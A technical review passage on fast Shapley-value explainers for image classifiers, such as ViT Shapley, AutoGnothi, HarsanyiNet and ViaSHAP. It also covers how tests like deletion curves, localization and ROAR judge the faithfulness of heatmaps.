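Someone who wants both a prediction and a heatmap from ViT Shapley has to store and run two large networks. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) introduces AutoGnothi, which freezes the classifier's weights and reuses its computations in a narrow side network that runs next to it. The side network represents each token with 96 numbers, compared with 768 in ViT-Base. Each of its blocks takes in the output of the corresponding frozen block, reduced to 96 numbers per token.

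Training has the same two stages as ViT Shapley. The side network first learns to act as a surrogate for masked images, and a copy of it then learns to output Shapley values. Because only the side network changes, training does not need to backpropagate through the large classifier or store the activations required to do so. After training, one pass produces both the prediction and the heatmap, and the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

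For a ViT-Base on ImageNette, *Gnothi Seauton* reports these savings:

| | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters of the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million | 98% |
| Memory for training the explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB | 77% |
| Computation for prediction and heatmap | 74.9 billion operations | 34.7 billion | 54% |
| Time for prediction and heatmap | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms | 44% |

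The memory figures were calculated for one image at a time, not measured. The last two rows compare AutoGnothi with the combination of a classifier and a separate explainer. A user who has already stored the predictions and only needs heatmaps would save much less, because AutoGnothi must still run the frozen classifier to feed the side network.

AutoGnothi's heatmaps scored about as well as ViT Shapley's, with an insertion score of 0.987 against 0.984 and a deletion score of 0.795 against 0.812. However, the ViT Shapley model in this comparison had a much worse deletion score than the 0.691 that Covert and colleagues report for theirs, possibly because it was trained on 2 images with 16 coalitions each per step instead of 64 images with 32. The experiments also did not compare AutoGnothi's estimates with converged Shapley values, so its estimation error is unknown.

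*Gnothi Seauton* presents two theorems as guarantees that the side networks can match full-sized ones. The theorem for the explainer is the bound of Covert and colleagues, under which a low excess loss means a small error. Only experiments, not the bound, can show whether a network with 2.4 million trainable parameters can reach a low excess loss. The theorem for the surrogate implies that, with enough training, the surrogate's divergence from the original predictions shrinks to zero. This can't be true in general, because even a perfect surrogate has a divergence above zero.

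The experiments also included two simpler designs. Freezing the classifier and training only a new output head for the explanations did not change its predictions but raised the deletion score by 0.141. Training the whole network for both tasks at once raised the score by 0.142 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.0%. The two tasks often called for opposite changes to the shared weights.

### Noisy labels and unequal weights

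The network can learn from rough estimates instead of labels that would take months to compute. In the three-patch game, the three pairs of opposite orders gave the head values of 7.5, 7.5 and 6. A network trained with squared error on such estimates minimizes its error by outputting their mean, which is 7, the true value. For a given image, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the network's output and the true value, plus the variance of the label, which the network cannot change. Training an explainer on noisy labels that take little computation is called stochastic amortization.

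Training on noisy Shapley estimates works only if those estimates are right on average. Permutation sampling is exactly unbiased, whereas Jethani and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as unbiased only on the basis of experiments. The explainer would learn any systematic error in the labels, and more training would not remove it. Noisier labels also require more images. An estimate from a single random order can be far off for any one patch, so the method relies on similarity between images at least as much as FastSHAP does.

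*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) keeps the label-free training but has the explainer learn weighted Shapley values, which can favour small or large coalitions instead of treating all sizes equally. Two parameters, α and β, set the preference. Weighted Shapley values keep symmetry, linearity and the dummy property but give up efficiency. The explainer's loss is almost the same, but training draws coalition sizes with different probabilities.

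Panda and colleagues tested FW-Shapley on small images by revealing pixels in order of importance and measuring the classifier's accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve was on average 27% higher than for FastSHAP, and both methods took 1.42 seconds per 1,000 images. FW-Shapley estimates a different quantity from Shapley values, so this result doesn't show that it estimates Shapley values better. It suggests that weighting all coalition sizes equally may not be the best choice for this test.

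The proof behind the method also has a gap, because it assumes that neighbouring coalition sizes have nearly equal weights. With α = 1 and β = 16, a setting that Panda and colleagues allow, their formula gives size-two coalitions 16 times the weight of size-one coalitions. The assumption therefore fails for the very small coalitions that the Shapley kernel draws most often, so the trained values may differ from the weighted Shapley values they are meant to estimate.

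### After how many images does an explainer pay for itself?

An explainer pays for itself once its training has taken less time than sampling would have taken for the same images. The passes through the explainer hardly matter, at about 10 milliseconds per image for ViT Shapley and 2.4 for FastSHAP. The reported training times give these estimates:

| Explainer | Training time | Time per image with KernelSHAP | Images to break even |
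|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes | 35 seconds, default settings | 250 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 694 minutes | 28 seconds, default settings | 1,500 |
| ViT Shapley, ImageNette | 19 hours | 4 minutes, same accuracy | 285 |
| ViT Shapley, ImageNette | 19 hours | 30 minutes to 2 hours, full convergence | 10–38 |

The FastSHAP training times seem to include training the surrogate. If KernelSHAP needs the same surrogate, that time counts toward both methods, and the break-even points fall to about 125 and 720 images. They would probably be even lower at equal accuracy, because Jethani and colleagues describe the KernelSHAP heatmaps as noisy.

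For ViT Shapley, the 4 minutes is the time needed for the 40,000 paired runs that match the explainer's accuracy, calculated from the speed Covert and colleagues report for full convergence. The last row favours the explainer unfairly, since the converged values are better than its own. The 19 hours were on two graphics cards and leave out the surrogate and any failed training attempts. Counting surrogate runs instead of hours avoids the difference in hardware. Training took about 30 million runs, as many as paired KernelSHAP needs for about 760 images.

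Better sampling would further raise the number of images needed before training an explainer saves time. If the 6.5-fold gain that regression-adjusted estimators achieve on tabular data also held for images, an explainer would need to process about 1,850 images to make up for its 19 hours of training. The ImageNette test set is slightly larger, with 1,962 images, and ViT Shapley can explain all of them in about 20 seconds once trained.

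An explainer is worth training for a whole dataset or for a model in daily use, but rarely for a few dozen pictures. Each new version of the classifier also needs a new explainer, or at least further training of the old one, so a team that updates its model every week has to explain enough images each week to justify the training. Limited training data is less of an obstacle. With a quarter of the Imagenette training data, FastSHAP still outperformed most of the methods it was compared with, and with a tenth, fewer than 1,000 images, it remained competitive.

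### Images unlike the training data

All of these accuracy figures come from test images in the same datasets as the training images, so they don't measure accuracy on other kinds of images.

An explainer infers from a new image's appearance which patches are likely to matter, without testing the classifier on partly hidden versions of the image. Suppose an explainer has trained only on horse photographs without logos, and a new picture has a logo that the classifier relies on. The explainer will probably give most of the credit to the horse, as it did for every other picture. KernelSHAP would hide the logo in half of its runs and record the drop in the score.

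KernelSHAP's errors also look different from the explainer's. A KernelSHAP heatmap with too few runs is visibly noisy, and more runs improve it. An explainer's heatmap can be wrong and still show a clean outline of a horse. Normalization gives that heatmap the correct total, so checking whether the values add up won't reveal the mistake. But if the shortfall before normalization is much larger than usual, the explainer has misjudged at least the total.

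This weakness matters because people often want an explanation when a prediction surprises them, and surprising predictions are more common for unusual images. One can test such a heatmap without knowing the true values by comparing it with a simple alternative, such as an equal split among all patches. The values in both heatmaps must add up to the right total. The test runs the surrogate on a sample of coalitions drawn with the Shapley kernel and computes each heatmap's mean squared error. The unavoidable part of the error, L*, is the same for both, so if the sample is large enough, the heatmap with the lower error is closer to the true Shapley values.

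For the dog, the squared errors add up to 65 for the explainer's values of 5, 5 and 3, and to about 82 for an equal split. The explainer's values are therefore better, and we can tell this without knowing the Shapley values of 7, 4.5 and 1.5. If an explainer's heatmap for an unusual photograph does not clearly beat the equal split, it is better to spend 4 minutes running paired KernelSHAP.

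## Can a classifier be trained to give its own Shapley values?

An explainer is a second network that describes the classifier, usually through a surrogate, and both the explainer and the surrogate add errors. A classifier that produced its own Shapley values along with its prediction would need neither. Some designs restrict the network so that its exact Shapley values can be computed from its internal numbers with simple arithmetic. Others leave a standard network nearly unchanged and add a loss that trains its outputs to be Shapley values.

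### Interactions among four inputs

Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a function of only a few inputs. Four patches have just 16 coalitions, so we can run the function on all of them. If a network's output is a sum of many such functions, the linearity axiom lets us add up their Shapley values to get the network's.

ShapNet (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) limits interactions in this way. According to *HarsanyiNet*, which proposes a rival design, the shallow version of ShapNet lets at most four inputs interact, and each prediction takes about 16 times the computation of an ordinary network. A deep version lets more inputs interact but loses the guarantee of exact values.

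Modeling interactions among four inputs can be enough for a table with few features. On census data with 12 features, the shallow ShapNet reached 84.1% accuracy, within half a percentage point of HarsanyiNet's. But on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it classified only 20.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### Units that need all of their patches

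HarsanyiNet allows interactions of any size. It builds the Harsanyi credits into the network by giving each unit its own set of patches. A unit's output depends only on the patches in its set and is zero if any of them is hidden, so the unit computes a logical AND. The class logit is a weighted sum of all the units' outputs.

Five units are enough for the dog image. The Shapley values divide each unit's contribution equally among the patches it needs:

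| Patches the unit needs | Contribution to the logit | Head gets | Body gets | Grass gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| body | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| head, body | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| head, grass | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| head, body, grass | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Hiding the grass switches off the two units that need it and leaves 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the logit for the head and body in the original game. In general, if unit u has the output zᵤ, the weight wᵤ and the patch set Rᵤ, the value of patch i is:

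φᵢ = Σ wᵤ zᵤ / |Rᵤ|, with the sum running over all units whose set Rᵤ contains i.

One pass through the network computes every zᵤ, so the Shapley values take only some additional multiplications and divisions.

An ordinary unit would not meet the AND condition, because a unit that adds up signals from the head and the body still responds to the head alone. HarsanyiNet therefore gives each unit a list of "children" in the previous layer. The unit outputs a weighted sum of their outputs, or zero if any child is inactive or the sum is negative. Its patch set is the union of its children's sets, so a unit with one child that responds to the head and another that responds to the body needs both patches to be active.

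The network also learns the lists. Every possible child has a trainable number, and the unit uses the children whose numbers are positive. This on-off rule has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Training also replaces the AND with a smoother version that still gives zero if any child is inactive.

*HarsanyiNet* checked the values on images by picking 12 foreground input variables at random, leaving all the others visible, and computing exact Shapley values from the 4,096 coalitions of those 12. For the ShapNets, it used their developers' published code and took the best of ten runs.

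| | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.2% | 40.2% | 93.9% |
| MNIST, error of the Shapley values | 0.0000001 | 0.0000004 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 89.3% | 20.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, error of the Shapley values | 0.00000007 | 0.0000002 | 0.41 |

The tiny errors of HarsanyiNet and the shallow ShapNet come from rounding. However, HarsanyiNet's values are exact for a game whose players are positions in a grid of features, which are not quite the same as patches of the image. An ordinary convolutional layer computes this grid from the image, and hiding a player means setting its features to zero rather than painting over pixels.

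The design also limits which interactions the network can learn. The CIFAR-10 model has ten blocks with 16 by 16 positions each, and all units at one position share a patch set, so the model can represent at most 2,560 of the 2²⁵⁶ possible interactions. These patch sets stay the same for every image. *HarsanyiNet* argues that this is enough because only a few interactions were strong, and most were close to zero, in several ordinary networks trained on tabular data and digits.

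ImageNet is much harder than these datasets. Fan and colleagues report that HarsanyiNet classifies 67.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.3% for a ResNet-50, even though it has 45 million parameters rather than 26 million and uses about 50% more computation. Users who need good accuracy on ordinary photographs would lose a lot by switching to HarsanyiNet.

### ViaSHAP: a prediction made of Shapley values

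*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, which needs no special units and works with any network that can be trained by gradient descent. The network outputs one number per feature and class, and the prediction for a class is the sum of its numbers. Training minimises the prediction loss plus β times the FastSHAP loss, with v(S) computed by the network being trained instead of a fixed surrogate. The network runs on the complete input to give the φᵢ and on the masked input to give v(S), using the same weights both times. Normalization is unnecessary because the prediction is the sum of the φᵢ.

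Alkhatib and colleagues state a theorem that the network with the lowest possible Shapley loss outputs the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. Their proof assumes that the lowest possible loss is zero. In that case, the score of every coalition equals the sum of its features' values, so the features don't interact. The proof therefore doesn't cover the networks people would train in practice, in which features interact and the prediction loss also affects training.

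They also give a bound for a loss of ε², under which a feature that never affects the prediction gets a value of at most 2ε. The bound assumes that no coalition has a squared error above ε², but the loss only limits the average. With 196 patches, any particular coalition of medium size has almost no weight in that average, so its squared error could be far larger than ε².

The experiments give better evidence of accuracy. On 25 tabular datasets, Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP's values with converged KernelSHAP values for the same model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of values are proportional. When the model omitted the final step that turns sums into probabilities, the similarity was above 0.94 on 21 of the datasets. The lowest was 0.68, on Indian Pines, which has roughly 200 spectral features and is therefore the closest in size to an image with 196 patches.

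They also trained the same kind of network with and without the Shapley loss and compared the two versions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. The AUCs differed by less than 0.01 on 20 of the 25 datasets, and the version with the Shapley loss did better on most of the others. Joint training therefore doesn't seem to harm predictions, at least on tabular data.

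Unlike FastSHAP, ViaSHAP works much better with some removal methods than with others. When Alkhatib and colleagues filled hidden features with values from 128 other examples instead of a fixed baseline, both the predictions and the explanations got worse. On the census data, the AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.888 and the cosine similarity from 0.98 to 0.45.

For images, they trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a U-Net on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with four masks per image. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98, but there were no plain versions of the same networks for comparison, so it's unclear whether the Shapley loss reduced accuracy. They tested the explanations by removing the half of each image with the highest values. This lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy-based score to 0.554, while removing the half chosen by a FastSHAP explainer for the same network lowered it only to 0.778. ViaSHAP also did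 better with the other two networks. The test shows that ViaSHAP's values identify important areas better than FastSHAP's, but unlike the tabular tests, it doesn't measure how far they are from the true Shapley values.

### Per-patch scores and a second pass

In a paper published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Fan and colleagues use essentially the same loss as ViaSHAP. Their contribution is to apply it to large pre-trained image models. They describe ViaSHAP as focused mainly on tables and small classification tasks.

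Their network turns a 224 by 224 image into 196 feature vectors, one per patch, and a final layer turns each vector into one score per class. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, this makes 196,000 scores per image. The 196 scores for a class form its heatmap, and their sum is the class's logit.

The score at a patch's position need not describe that patch. In a transformer, attention mixes information from the whole image into every token, so the token for the grass could end up with the full score of 13 for "dog" and the tokens for the head and body with zero. The prediction would still be correct. A second pass through the same network corrects for this. It processes a masked copy of the image, with the mask drawn from the Shapley kernel, and the Shapley loss is:

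[ (sum of the second pass's scores) − (sum of the first pass's scores for the visible patches) ]²

Suppose the first pass outputs 7, 4.5 and 1.5 for the head, body and grass, and the grass is hidden in the second pass. The head and body might now get 5.5 and 3.5, which add up to 9. Their total in the first pass was 11.5, so the squared error is 6.25. The loss depends on the second pass's scores only through their sum. If all patches are hidden, there are no scores to add, so every class has a logit of zero and all classes are equally likely.

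For a ViT-Base, Fan and colleagues remove the extra token normally used for prediction and hide patches by leaving out their tokens. A ResNet-50 needs a larger change because its last stage normally halves the resolution to a 7 by 7 grid. They change the step size of one layer to keep the grid at 14 by 14. The network can't skip pixels, so they set hidden patches to zero and afterwards keep only the features at visible positions. Neighbouring black patches can still affect these features, but the network is trained on such images throughout, and this kind of training greatly reduced missingness bias in experiments by Jain and colleagues.

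The second pass happens only during training. Masks drawn from the Shapley kernel keep half of the patches on average, so with one mask per image, a vision transformer processes about 50% more tokens per training step. A ResNet processes the complete grid even when patches are masked, so the second pass doubles the work.

### Accuracy and computation

Fan and colleagues compare several self-explaining models on ImageNet. B-cosified models are pre-trained networks converted so that their weights align with the relevant parts of the input. BagNet builds its prediction from the features of small patches.

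| Model | Accuracy | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 75.0% | 86 million | 17.6 billion |
| ViT-Base, B-cosified | 75.3% | 86 million | 17.8 billion |
| ViT-Base, Fan and colleagues | 76.8% | 86 million | 17.6 billion |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 26 million | 4.1 billion |
| ResNet-50, B-cosified | 76.5% | 26 million | 4.3 billion |
| ResNet-50, Fan and colleagues | 76.3% | 26 million | 6.6 billion |
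| ProtoPNet | 72.3% | 29 million | 4.4 billion |
| HarsanyiNet | 67.1% | 45 million | 6.1 billion |
| BagNet | 63.5% | 18 million | 16.4 billion |

The transformer needs no extra computation to produce the heatmap, whereas a separate ViT-Base explainer would at least double the number of operations. For the ResNet-50, the finer grid raises the number of operations by about 60%. The B-cosified ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate and needs much less computation, so the advantage of joint training in this table is clearest for transformers.

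Fan and colleagues conclude that their framework improves classification, by 1.8 points for the transformer and 1.0 for the ResNet, but their comparison doesn't show that the Shapley loss is the reason. They describe the baselines as pre-trained, while their own models start from pre-trained weights and then train further. The gain might come from the extra training, the masked images, the new way of combining patches or, for the ResNet, the finer grid. A fair control would be the same modified network with the same amount of fine-tuning and λ set to zero.

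The weaker conclusion, that the heatmaps come without a large loss of accuracy, has better support. The tabular comparison in ViaSHAP also supports it, but the AutoGnothi experiments do not, because training one whole network for both prediction and explanation lowered accuracy by 4.0%. That network had a separate output for each task, while here the explanation is made of the same numbers as the prediction, which may reduce the conflict between the two.

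### Matching images with text

Fan and colleagues also apply the method to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and scores how well they match by cosine similarity. CLIP normally uses one vector for the whole image, but their version gives each patch its own and scores a caption by summing the patches' similarities to it. These similarities are also the heatmap for the caption. The patch vectors don't depend on the text, so one pass over an image gives heatmaps for any number of captions.

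They left the text encoder's design unchanged and fine-tuned the model on CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images. They then tested it on two other datasets of captioned photographs. The table shows how often the correct match ranked first.

| Search | CLIP | B-cosified | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, image for a text | 42.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| MS COCO, text for an image | 58.7% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
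| Flickr30k, image for a text | 71.2% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Flickr30k, text for an image | 85.7% | 86.0% | 85.5% |

All differences from the original CLIP are 0.4 points or less, including when the correct match only has to be among the first five. Fan and colleagues mention extra training on CC3M only for their own model and the B-cosified one, so comparing those two is fairer than comparing either with the original CLIP. Neither of the two is consistently better than the other.

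### What joint training does to interactions

For a fixed classifier, interactions set a minimum Shapley loss, which is 52/6 for the dog. Joint training also changes the classifier, so this minimum can change. The consequences described here follow from the formulas of Alkhatib and colleagues and Fan and colleagues, not from an experiment.

The formulas support the claim that the outputs can be exact Shapley values, even for a model with interactions. Suppose a very flexible network moves one point from the grass to the head in its output for the complete photograph. The total stays at 13, so the classification loss doesn't change. The scores of the masked images can also stay the same, because they come from separate passes. Only the fit between the output and those scores changes, and the Shapley values give the best fit for a given total. The outputs are therefore the trained model's exact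 Shapley values when the overall loss is as low as possible. A real network only gets close to this minimum.

However, training can also improve the fit by changing the scores of masked images. In the example with the grass hidden, the second pass gave 9, while the first pass's scores for the head and body added up to 11.5. The loss pushes the 9 up as hard as it pushes the 11.5 down. The classification loss doesn't resist this directly because it uses only complete images. For the dog, training could change the scores like this:

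| Visible patches | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Logit of an additive model | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 13 |

Both models give the complete photograph a logit of 13, and both have the Shapley values 7, 4.5 and 1.5. But the Shapley loss falls from 52/6 in the original model to zero in the second, because the second has no interactions. This makes the second model's heatmap easier to use, because hiding the head lowers the logit by exactly the head's Shapley value of 7. In the original model, hiding the head lowered the logit by 11.

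If the loss were zero for all images and all coalitions, the whole classifier would have to be additive. When a coalition has only one visible patch, the second pass's score can depend only on that patch and its position. With zero loss, the first pass must give the patch the same score. The head would then get 7 in every photograph with those pixels in that place, even if the rest of the picture showed a poster on a wall. BagNet's accuracy of 63.5% suggests that relying on small patches alone lowers accuracy considerably on ImageNet, so the classification loss should keep the model from becoming fully additive. The weight λ, or β in ViaSHAP, determines how close it comes.

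High accuracy doesn't prove that the original interactions have been preserved, though. Many classifiers still recognise a dog when half of the patches are hidden, and their logit might stay close to 13. An additive explanation predicts only about 6.5 for an average half of the picture, so the squared error is about 42. Fan and colleagues' network can avoid this error and still recognise dogs just as well. It adds up the scores of the visible patches, so if each patch keeps its score, an average half of the patches gives half of the logit. The other classes' logits shrink in the same proportion, so "dog" still ranks first.

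This also allows an unwanted solution, in which the network recognises the dog from whatever is visible and gives every patch the same score, 13/196. With half of the patches hidden, the two passes would still give almost the same scores. With only one patch visible, the network might recognise nothing and output zero, but the squared error would be only (13/196)², or about 0.004. The classifier could keep its full accuracy and have a very low Shapley loss while its heatmap was a single colour. The equal scores would even be nearly correct Shapley values for that model.

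The heatmaps that Fan and colleagues show highlight objects, so their training did not end in this solution. Still, a low Shapley loss is weaker evidence of a useful heatmap in joint training than in FastSHAP, where the explainer's targets come from a surrogate that has learned to predict the original model's output. One remedy would be to apply the classification loss to the masked images as well. The classifier would then need to give the head alone a higher "dog" score than the grass alone, because the head is better evidence of a dog.

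Alkhatib and colleagues found that ViaSHAP's values became more accurate as they increased β, while its predictions hardly changed until β exceeded about 200 and training broke down. The network may have become better at estimating Shapley values, or its features may have interacted less, which would make the values easier to estimate. One could distinguish these explanations by computing converged Shapley values for each β and measuring the squared error they leave. If this error shrinks relative to the variation in the scores as β increases, the model has become more additive.

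Joint training avoids the surrogate, which Fan and colleagues see as a weakness of FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, but the Shapley values it produces still describe a retrained network. A hospital that wants to know why its current classifier flagged an X-ray would get an explanation of a different classifier, which might reach the same diagnosis from different parts of the image.

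## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested?

Comparing an explainer's output with converged Shapley values measures how accurately the explainer estimates them, but not whether Shapley values describe what the classifier depends on. For a real network, nobody has a correct heatmap to compare them with, which is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls evaluating an attribution method harder than producing one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the right explanation depends on the trained network, whose shortcuts nobody knows in advance.

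Researchers therefore use proxies. Most of these hide parts of the image and check whether the model's output changes as the heatmap predicts.

### Tests of the ranking

Insertion and deletion follow the model's score as patches appear or disappear in order of importance. For their ImageNet comparison, Fan and colleagues use two relatives of the deletion test:

- AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the model's confidence when the most important pixels are removed. Higher is better.
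- The log-odds score is the logarithm of the odds of the class after such a removal. Lower is better.

The log-odds score tests whether the top pixels are necessary for the prediction, because a low score is good only if those pixels have been removed. Fan and colleagues describe it instead as a test of whether the pixels are sufficient.

Suppose the only other class for the dog image has a logit of 0, so the logit for "dog" is also its log-odds. The table shows the results of removing one patch and then two, first in the order of the Shapley values and then in a bad order.

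| Order of removal | Log-odds after each removal | Average log-odds | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, body | 2, 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| grass, body | 9, 4 | 6.5 | 0.009 |

Both scores are computed from the same masked images, so doing well on both is more like passing one test than passing two independent ones.

Insertion and deletion tests can disagree. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compared attribution methods on three kinds of image classifier and found that the methods ranked best by deletion could be ranked worst by insertion. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found a similar disagreement when comparing variants of Shapley values on tasks outside vision. Variants that concentrated credit on a few features did better on insertion, while variants whose attributions changed little under small changes to the input did better on deletion.

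### Tests of the values

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the sizes of the attributions into account, not just their ranking. It hides many different sets of n patches and computes the correlation between two quantities:

- the sum of the attributions of the hidden patches
- the drop in the model's score, v(all patches) − v(visible patches)

The result is averaged over many images, and higher is better. Covert and colleagues' version of the faithfulness correlation from Bhatt and colleagues uses the same calculation but pools sets of all sizes.

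When n = 1, leave-one-out gets a perfect correlation by construction, because its attributions are the same drops the test measures. Covert and colleagues found that leave-one-out did best when nearly all patches stayed visible, while ViT Shapley did best overall, especially when few were visible. Neither test checks whether the attributions add up to the total that efficiency requires, so multiplying every attribution by ten violates efficiency but leaves both correlations unchanged.

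When the test mixes hidden sets of all sizes, a heatmap can get a good correlation just by having positive values everywhere, because hiding more patches usually lowers the score more. For the six partial coalitions of the dog image, the Shapley values have a correlation of 0.97 with the drops in score. A heatmap that gives all three patches the same value still has a correlation of 0.58, even though it contains no information about which patch matters.

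In Covert and colleagues' results on ImageNette, Grad-CAM, RISE and four other methods had faithfulness correlations between 0.68 and 0.71 for the true class, close to ViT Shapley's 0.711. For the other classes, the same six methods fell to about −0.68, while ViT Shapley reached 0.672. This is probably because hiding patches tends to raise the probability of a wrong class, so heatmaps with only positive values predict a change in the wrong direction. ViT Shapley's lead for the true class is therefore weak evidence that it is more faithful, but its result for the other classes reflects an ability to get the sign right.

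Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks and also found that the faithfulness correlation hardly distinguished between the methods.

SaCo, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, correlates the attributions of groups of pixels with the groups' actual effect on the prediction. A higher score means a more faithful explanation. Fan and colleagues use ten groups. If the groups are equally large, each has as many pixels as about 20 patches, so the test can't detect errors within a group.

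### Does the heatmap cover the object?

Localization tests compare a heatmap with an outline or box drawn by a person around the object. The pointing game, for instance, checks whether the heatmap's highest value lies on the object. Fan and colleagues use a threshold to turn each heatmap into a black-and-white mask and measure how well the mask matches the object's outline.

Localization tests check whether a heatmap highlights the object in an image. They don't run the model on changed images, so they can't detect whether the model used the object. If a classifier relies on the lawn around an object, a correct heatmap would highlight the lawn and fail the test. Fan and colleagues treat their good results on these tests as support for their explanations, but the results mainly show that the heatmaps would be useful for finding objects.

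Bounding boxes can also make the test too easy. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and similar methods had the best localization scores on most networks when scored against boxes. A stricter comparison with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this success was a ceiling effect.

A Shapley method can do well on localization tests but poorly on tests that remove important pixels. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), KernelSHAP with 80 image regions scored 0.965 in the pointing game, a localization test, compared with 0.789 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. KernelSHAP did worse than SmoothGrad on both pixel-removal tests, scoring 6.26 against 6.05 and 5.81 against 5.17 (lower is better). On the second, it was only slightly better than the plain gradient, which scored 5.91.

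### Judging masking methods by masking

The removal tests measure how the model's score changes as patches are added or removed, and Shapley values are averages of such changes. A method built on masking therefore has an advantage in these tests. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this connection.

Covert and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests on the same fine-tuned classifier, or surrogate, that supplied the scores for training ViT Shapley. *Gnothi Seauton* also scores masked images with a surrogate. A good result is therefore direct evidence of faithfulness to the surrogate, but only indirect evidence of faithfulness to the original classifier. Covert and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring accuracy with a separate network trained on masked images. ViT Shapley still did best, so its lead doesn't depend on one surrogate.

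The usual reply to the circularity objection is that faithfulness means dependence on the content that the tests remove. If hiding a patch never changes the output, whatever else is visible, the model doesn't depend on that patch, even if the patch has a large gradient or receives a lot of attention. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) similarly argues that an explanation should approximate the model's causal structure, which one can estimate by intervening on the input.

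This is a good defence of removal tests in general. Anyone who prefers a heatmap that fails them has to say what other kind of dependence it measures. Using masks to produce a heatmap doesn't guarantee a good score either. Leave-one-out had a deletion score of 0.917 on ImageNette, much worse than LRP's 0.779, although LRP passes relevance backwards through the network without masking anything.

But the reply leaves open which removals should count and what should replace the hidden patches. Someone who prefers baseline removal would be right to reject a test that uses a surrogate if the question is which pixels the original network uses.

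### Unfamiliar images

Missingness bias can distort these tests too, because the mask itself may cause part of the drop in the model's output. Hesse and colleagues measured this distortion for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They divided each image into 16 large patches and deleted one at a time, then scored the heatmap by the rank correlation between its total for each patch and the drop in the logit when that patch was deleted.

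They ran this single-deletion test on the original network and on a copy fine-tuned with one random patch deleted from half of the training images. Fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy on complete images, which rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. The table also includes a test that deletes patches cumulatively. Higher values are better in all three columns.

| Method | Cumulative deletion, original network | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network |
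|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank or random image to the real one; the table shows the version with random images. It is far behind in the first column and ahead in the last. Across all methods, the two single-deletion rankings still have a correlation of 0.89, so fine-tuning mostly reorders methods with similar scores, and switching from cumulative to single deletion affects the rankings more.

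The copy was trained to handle only one missing patch. Insertion and deletion tests also hide most of the image, so they need a network trained with many missing patches, like the surrogates of Covert and colleagues.

### ROAR and the shape of the mask

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which retrains the network as part of the test. For each attribution method, researchers compute heatmaps for all training and test images, remove the top-ranked part of every image, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. They then repeat the process with larger parts removed, and accuracy falls quickly if the method is good.

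The new network was trained on masked images, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but the shapes of the masks may now help it identify the class. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels of a dog on a lawn, it leaves a black, dog-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the most precise heatmaps get the worst scores.

Covert and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They removed important patches from ImageNette images and measured accuracy in four ways:

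| Network that classifies the masked images | Result for ViT Shapley |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Accuracy falls faster than with any other method |
| Separate network trained on random masks | Accuracy falls faster than with any other method |
| Network retrained on each method's masks, as in ROAR | Several other methods do better |
| The same, without positional embeddings | Best when few patches are removed |

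Positional embeddings encode where each patch sits in the image. Without them, the transformer still receives the remaining patches but can't infer the shape of the hole. ViT Shapley's recovery therefore supports the suspicion that its masks had revealed the object's position and shape. The evidence is incomplete because the recovery was limited to small deletions, and removing the embeddings also removes legitimate information about how the visible patches fit together.

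Hesse and colleagues avoid leakage by choosing the deleted patch at random during fine-tuning. In terms of information theory, the information that a mask M gives about the class C is:

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. If the mask doesn't depend on the class, the two are equal and the mask contains no information about the class. ROAR can't meet this condition, because its masks come from heatmaps, which depend on the image. It also trains a different network for each explanation method, so the methods no longer explain the same model.

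ROAR has a further weakness when an image contains redundant evidence. If a heatmap correctly marks the first logo in the horse pictures with two logos, ROAR removes that logo but leaves the second one visible. The retrained network can then rely on the second logo and keep its accuracy, although the original classifier would have failed.

### Scores from different papers and different models

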